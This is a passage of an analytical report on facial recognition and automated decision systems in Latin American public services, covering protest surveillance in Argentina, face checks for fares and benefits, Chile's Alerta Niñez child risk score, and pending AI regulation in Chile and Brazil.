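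In the best-known São Paulo case, ViaQuatro, the private operator of a metro line, had used cameras to read passengers' emotions as they looked at advertisements. In 2018 Idec, a consumer organisation, obtained an order to stop the cameras. In 2021 a court confirmed that they were illegal because passengers had not consented, and awarded 100,000 reais in collective damages.

The metro adopted facial recognition despite that victory. Venturini and Garay list a separate São Paulo Metro project among the systems that courts had stopped, but Caeiro reports that the company introduced facial recognition on its Red line in June 2021 and planned to extend it to four lines by 2023. Other lawsuits against cameras on the city's public transport were pending in 2021.

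### Facial recognition at protests

In 2021 Venturini and Garay warned that governments could use facial recognition to identify protesters, and Argentina has since provided the clearest examples. Derechos Digitales describes LUNA, a Russian program that the federal police reportedly tested from 2018 and bought in 2024. After a 2022 protest in which people threw stones at Congress, the police reportedly used it to compare images from the scene with the national identity registry. A page from the criminal file gave a 99.19% probability that two images showed the same person. That figure warrants caution because a search of millions of registered faces can find several people who look very alike.

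After a pensioners' protest on 12 March 2025, the security ministry sought the arrest of at least 29 people, reportedly identified with LUNA. The account rests on press reports, since the authorities have refused to release technical details or the contract, and it is not known what became of the criminal cases. In the same month a court barred the government from taking welfare benefits away from protesters, a penalty President Javier Milei had announced in 2023. (In 2022, as a member of Congress, Milei had shared posts about the ruling against the Buenos Aires cameras.)

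The national government says it does not run live facial recognition in the streets. It told Amnesty International that trained officers use the software afterwards, in court-authorised investigations, and treat a match as only one part of their assessment. This is much closer to a targeted search than the Buenos Aires system was. But police can still identify a protester from footage months later, so people deciding whether to attend a protest have only limited reassurance.

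Identifying people has also become cheaper. In October 2025 the ministry paid US$33,500 for a licence from Clearview AI, a US company that says it has collected more than 70 billion images of faces from the internet. An investigator using this software needs only a photograph, which can come from a phone or a newspaper. Amnesty International has no evidence of how the ministry uses the licence. A purchase this small would be easy to miss in a survey like Al Sur's.

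Elsewhere, the evidence consists mostly of announcements. Peru's police said they would use facial recognition and drones at marches in Lima in September 2025, but Derechos Digitales did not know whether this had led to any prosecutions. Before protests in November 2019, Colombia's police announced that a helicopter camera would identify people who disturbed public order, but they later admitted that the system was still being tested and had not been used. The Colombian organisation Dejusticia concluded that the announcement was meant to discourage people from protesting, which it could do even if the camera did not work.

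It is harder to establish whether people actually stay away. Amnesty International interviewed 21 residents of Buenos Aires between October and December 2025, including journalists, activists, pensioners and students. Some said they now chose their protests more carefully or avoided them, and others said they wrote less freely on social media. The interviews show that fear of surveillance changes what some people do, but they do not show how many people it affects. They also cannot isolate the effect of facial recognition, because the same people had reason to fear drones, social media monitoring and police violence.

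## Automated public services and the rules for AI

Many people cannot do without a pension or a bus, so identification is harder for them to avoid there than at a protest, which they can stay away from. Venturini and Garay found that facial recognition controlled access to economic, social and cultural rights, such as welfare benefits, in ten of the 38 systems in the 2021 survey. In six, it controlled access to civil and political rights, such as getting an identity document.

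### Face checks for fares and benefits

In the 2019 report, Garay describes a system on the Valparaíso metro that checked whether students and older people were lending their reduced-fare cards to others. In a survey two years later, Venturini and Garay said that what seems to be the same project had never operated. The survey is more likely to be right, since its researchers checked the status of each system, but neither text explains the difference.

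São Paulo had installed cameras on public transport about two years earlier to catch people using someone else's discount, and by 2019 the system had blocked more than 300,000 travel cards. The city also planned to abolish anonymous cards and make passengers register their identity and address. Garay points out that migrants and homeless people, who may have no papers or fixed address, could lose their means of getting around.

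These checks are used for authentication, so the main danger is that the software rejects the rightful cardholder. What happens to that person then depends on whether anyone can overrule the software. Argentina's Digital Identity System lets people prove who they are to the state by comparing their face with the national registry. Eduardo Ferreyra of the Association for Civil Rights told Garay about people who failed the check and had no other way to prove their identity. They were told to try again, which doesn't help if the problem is the photograph on file.

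Even a fairly accurate check can block many rightful users. Suppose passengers make 100,000 journeys with discount cards, 2,000 of them with a borrowed card. The software catches 1,800 of the borrowed cards, but also rejects the rightful holder on 1% of the other 98,000 journeys, or 980 times. About 35% of its 2,780 rejections are wrong. Officials could lower the threshold for a match to reject fewer rightful holders, but more borrowed cards would get through.

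The usual defence is that such checks prevent fraud, which is a legitimate aim. Operators lose money when passengers lend their cards, and comparing a passenger with one photograph is much less intrusive than searching a crowd. Face checks can also save people trouble. Brazilian pensioners have to prove every year that they are still alive, and Venturini and Garay describe an app that was to replace the visit in person with a selfie. This is an improvement for people who have difficulty travelling, provided that an office stays open for those whose selfie fails.

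The defence depends on figures, however, and Garay found none for Valparaíso on either the money lost to lent cards or the cost of the system. São Paulo blocked 300,000 cards, but that count does not show how many had been misused. To justify the cameras, the city would have to compare the fares it recovered with the price of the system and the number of people it wrongly blocked. It would also have to show that inspectors checking a photograph on the card could not do the job about as well.

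Ecuador's plan was more serious because the people affected were poorer. The Ministry of Economic and Social Inclusion wanted to use facial recognition to register children, older people and people with disabilities who lived in extreme poverty and used its services. Valeria Betancourt, of the Association for Progressive Communications, told Garay that there was no information available on what was wrong with the existing registration method. She also doubted that the state could keep the data safe. In September 2019, when Ecuador had no data protection law, the public had learned of a leak of 18 gigabytes of data on nearly everyone in the country.

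A mother who needs the money to feed her children can hardly refuse the check when she registers, so her signature is weak evidence that she accepts it, though a ministry might call it consent. Her consent would mean more if she could instead show a document at a counter and receive the same benefit just as quickly. Venturini and Garay add that such systems protect the rights of people who depend on state assistance less than those of everyone else. In the Valparaíso project, for example, a passenger who could afford the full fare would not have had to prove anything.

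### Canales on automated decisions

Besides using face checks to verify identity, governments use software to help decide who should receive a service. *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About AI?* (2020), a report by María Paz Canales of Derechos Digitales, is about this second use. Garay edited the report, but the arguments are Canales's.

Canales observes that most of what Latin American governments call AI is more modest software that sorts large amounts of data and makes or assists decisions. She thinks this automated decision-making deserves scrutiny whatever it is called. She first asks what a system is for. Some systems are meant to save public money and others to help people exercise their rights. The two aims are compatible, but a government that considers only savings may never notice the harm to people's rights. Governments that skip the question of purpose show what she calls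 techno-solutionism, the belief that buying technology can solve a social problem.

She also objects that records collected in an unequal society reflect its past discrimination, and that software trained on them can carry that discrimination into future decisions. She thinks data protection law helps only in part, because it protects individuals, while an automated system can disadvantage a whole neighbourhood or social group.

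In footnotes, Canales gives three examples of software that affects people who cannot consent to it or appeal: Prometea in Argentina's courts, Prisma in Colombia's criminal justice system, and Alerta Niñez, a Chilean system for finding children at risk. A later study of Alerta Niñez allows a closer check of her description.

### A risk score for Chilean children

The system was meant to identify children at risk before anyone harmed them. CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, describes growing calls for the Chilean state to do more to protect children, and on his first day in office in 2018, President Sebastián Piñera promised that it would. The social development ministry then hired Adolfo Ibáñez University and a team from Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, the only bidders, to build the system's model. *The Child Alert System* (Valderrama, 2021), a study for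 Derechos Digitales, reconstructs how the system worked.

The developers used records of about 3.9 million children under 16, with up to 280 variables for each child. Of these variables, 75 came from the child protection service, SENAME, and 57 from education records. Others covered the family's social and economic situation, risks during the mother's pregnancy, and crime within 300 and 1,000 metres of the home.

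The model calculates a risk score for each child. No database records every violation of a child's rights, so the developers needed a substitute they could count. The prototype worked best at predicting whether the authorities would separate a child from the family within two years. Depending on age, the 5% of children with the highest scores included 69% to 78% of those the authorities later separated from their families.

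That is a good result, but it does not show how many of the high-scoring children were never separated from their families, and the developers did not publish that figure. Suppose the authorities separate 500 of every 100,000 children. The model gives high scores to 5,000 children, including 350 of those 500. The other 4,650, or 93% of the high scorers, stay with their families. Some of them may still need help, so their scores are not all mistakes. But a case manager who reads a high score as a prediction of separation would usually be wrong.

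A coordinator at a municipal children's office receives a list ranked by score and assigns the cases to case managers. The case manager tries three times in ten working days to reach the family and invite it to take part. If the family agrees, the manager visits the home, makes an assessment and draws up a support plan lasting up to four months. The coordinator and case managers may depart from the ranking, and officials described the score as only one source of information among several. Even so, the model had identified 56.8% of the children receiving help in November 2020.

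A family can refuse the assessment, and the case manager then closes the case. The ministry's monitoring report, *Piloto Oficina Local de la Niñez*, confirms that in 2021 the programme served families who had agreed to take part. But the model has already scored the child by the time the family can refuse. The consent form mentions data for "targeting" services but not a risk score. Valderrama found no procedure for compensating a family for a mistake, and no public document explaining whether parents could see or correct the data.

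Canales was therefore right about the scoring, which families could not refuse or appeal, but her description does not fit the help, which was voluntary. The developers found that the model was better at detecting risk in poor families, because richer ones use fewer public services and leave fewer records. They considered this bias less worrying than bias in a criminal court, since a high score led to an offer of support. Valderrama replies that parents may experience an unexpected visit as an accusation, and that more visits to poor neighbourhoods can produce more alerts there. Neither side could settle the matter, because the ministry refused to release figures on the social background of the children on the list, saying that they might identify the children.

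Valderrama thinks the system could still be worth trying if the ministry published how the model works and let people challenge its results. His study describes the situation in early 2021, when the offices were still a pilot without a law of their own. Chile now has a regulation on a tool for detecting risks to children's rights, cited in a notice in the official gazette, Diario Oficial (2026). The tool may be a successor to Alerta Niñez, but the notice does not establish this.

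### What the later case studies add

Valderrama's study is part of the "AI and Inclusion" series, which Derechos Digitales started in 2019. García (2024) compares the series' ten cases, from seven countries, in *Inteligencia artificial en el Estado*. The cases are exploratory studies of systems that the organisation chose, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Several cases support Canales's remark about modest technology. Paraguay's job-matching site, EmpleaPY, was supposed to make automated decisions, but ministry staff told researchers that it did not yet use AI and that they still grouped candidates by hand. PretorIA, at Colombia's Constitutional Court, sorts and labels rulings on claims of fundamental rights violations, but the judges decide which cases to review. A tool like this needs accurate labels, but it does not seem as threatening as a camera network.

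Errors can also enter before the software runs. Chilean police used a crime prediction system in 58 stations, feeding it crime reports, arrests and the locations of places such as banks and bus stops. Arrests depend partly on where the police already patrol, so the system could send officers back to the same streets. In Colombia, prosecutors used IBM's Watson to search written accounts of crimes for links between cases. If an official left out a detail when typing an account, Watson could make a false link or miss a real one.

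In perhaps the most telling case, the Brazilian state company Dataprev compared several government databases to automatically select recipients of emergency aid during the pandemic. The researchers criticised the government for disclosing too little about these decisions, while an official website published recipients' full names and the amounts they had received. The government said the list helped prevent fraud, but it also exposed poor people's finances to their neighbours and did not help rejected applicants understand the decision.

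The cases also give concrete examples of public agencies depending on suppliers. Microsoft provided tools for Brazil's employment service, and the Colombian prosecutors' system relied entirely on IBM. Researchers had trouble getting information throughout. Buenos Aires gave vague answers about its chatbot, Boti, which was handling 26 million interactions a month in early 2022. The city had not answered a second request when the study ended. Some projects disappeared after a pilot or a change of government, before researchers could examine them.

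### Surveillance as a question of democracy

Venturini and Garay end the 2021 survey by arguing that facial recognition is a political question about what kind of society people want, rather than a technical problem. The argument applies to benefits as well as to street cameras. In their account, weak data protection, poorly controlled public spending and a history of authoritarian government make it easy for the technology to spread in Latin America. Insecurity and austerity add to the demand for quick solutions, and politicians present imported technology as development. They warn that the result could be a "technically assisted" authoritarianism that preserves old inequalities.

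The best support for this argument is that better software would not fix many of these problems. Even with a perfect face check, poor people would still have to prove their identity more often than rich people, and a perfect risk score would not give parents a right to see it. Only a legislature, a court or a public authority can decide these questions.

But Venturini and Garay go too far when they deny that the problem is technical. The Argentine applicants whose only option was to try again needed a working alternative, which an engineer and a clerk could have provided without waiting for a more equal society. Technical choices, such as where to set the threshold and how long to keep an image, also determine how many people a system harms. A democratic debate would have to address these choices.

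Their point about imported technology also needs qualification. Buying a system from abroad can make it harder to inspect, but building it locally does not make officials more open about it. Dataprev is Brazilian and state-owned, yet its use in the emergency aid programme raised the same complaints about secrecy.

Rich countries have considered or used the same kind of child protection model as Chile, and critics there raise the same objections about poverty and stigma. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the New Zealand part of the Chilean project, had helped design a similar model in 2012 for New Zealand's government, which never used it. She also led the development of one that Allegheny County, in the US state of Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016. According to Valderrama, the New Zealand and Allegheny models differed from Chile's because they underwent extensive independent reviews of their ethics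 and effects, and researchers published articles about them. Chile had commissioned an audit, but its results were not public when he wrote.

This comparison suggests that the strength of public oversight matters more than the region. Oversight also varies within Latin America. When García wrote in late 2024, Brazil had a modern data protection law and an authority to enforce it, while Paraguay had only a law on credit data. A label such as "the Global South" would hide that difference. The label is still a useful reminder that a tool may arrive in a country without the reviews it had elsewhere.

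### The rules for AI

Canales sums up her view of regulation as "ethics is not enough". By 2019, researchers had counted more than 80 sets of principles and guidelines for AI, and she doubted that Latin America needed another. She wanted binding rules for systems that affect rights, with impact assessments during design and use. Garay used similar reasoning in 2025 when he objected to the words "ethical dimensions" in a United Nations text, although his objection concerned internet governance in general.

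Derechos Digitales takes the same position in García's study. García argues that human rights treaties already bind governments when they use AI, even if a private company supplies it. Before adopting a system, a government should assess its effects and let the people concerned take part in the decision. García also cites the UN human rights office's recommendation of a moratorium, or even a ban, on technologies that cannot be used in line with human rights. He sees no need in principle for a special AI law on transparency, because general laws on access to information already cover these systems, though it is difficult to get officials to obey them.

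Governments have adopted some of their critics' language. Chile's updated *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) promises technology that serves people and lists ethics, inclusion and responsibility as its principles. But such a policy gives a rejected applicant little to rely on in court, so the bills before the Chilean and Brazilian congresses matter more.

García reports that both bills classify AI systems by risk, much as the European Union's AI law does. The EU law prohibits a few uses and places strict duties, such as human oversight and record keeping, on "high-risk" ones. Its high-risk category includes certain systems for public benefits, employment, policing and the courts, so it would cover some of the ten cases. Under a law like this, a ministry would have to document and test a model for scoring children before using it.

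The effect of a ban on facial recognition depends largely on its exceptions. The EU law bans the police from using it live in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. The version of bill 2338/2023 that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 also contains a ban, but its exceptions include recapturing fugitives, which might allow a system like the one in Buenos Aires. In 2021 Venturini and Garay complained that most attempts to regulate biometric identification seemed more concerned with validating it than with protecting rights, and they could make the same complaint about an exception this broad.

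Supporters of lighter rules can reasonably argue that regulation may hamper innovation. Assessments and audits cost money, and a small local company may find them harder to afford than Microsoft or IBM would, which could deepen the dependence that Derechos Digitales criticises. Delay can also hurt people. Brazil had to pay emergency aid quickly to millions who were not on any welfare list, and a year-long review would not have helped them. Canales answers that regulation need not harm innovation, but she offers no evidence. A better answer is to match the requirements to the possible harm, with little paperwork for a tool that labels court rulings and much more for one that can stop a payment. In an emergency, a government could pay first and review the system soon afterwards.

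The state's interest in fares and pensions is financial, and officials can measure it. The security argument, that police need freedom to use a tool that finds dangerous people, therefore does not apply there, whatever its merits for a targeted search.

By May 2026, Chile's bill, number 16.821, had passed the Chamber of Deputies and was before the Senate, according to a briefing from Chile's congressional library, the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional. Brazil's bill went to the country's Chamber of Deputies after its Senate vote. The status of either bill may have changed since.

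Meanwhile, secrecy about automated decisions has continued. In September 2025 Chile's Council for Transparency reviewed what central government bodies disclosed about automated systems that affect access to subsidies, benefits and services, and found gaps, Radio Nuevo Mundo reported in *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). The council had already recommended what public bodies should publish about their algorithms, and the new law could make publication compulsory.
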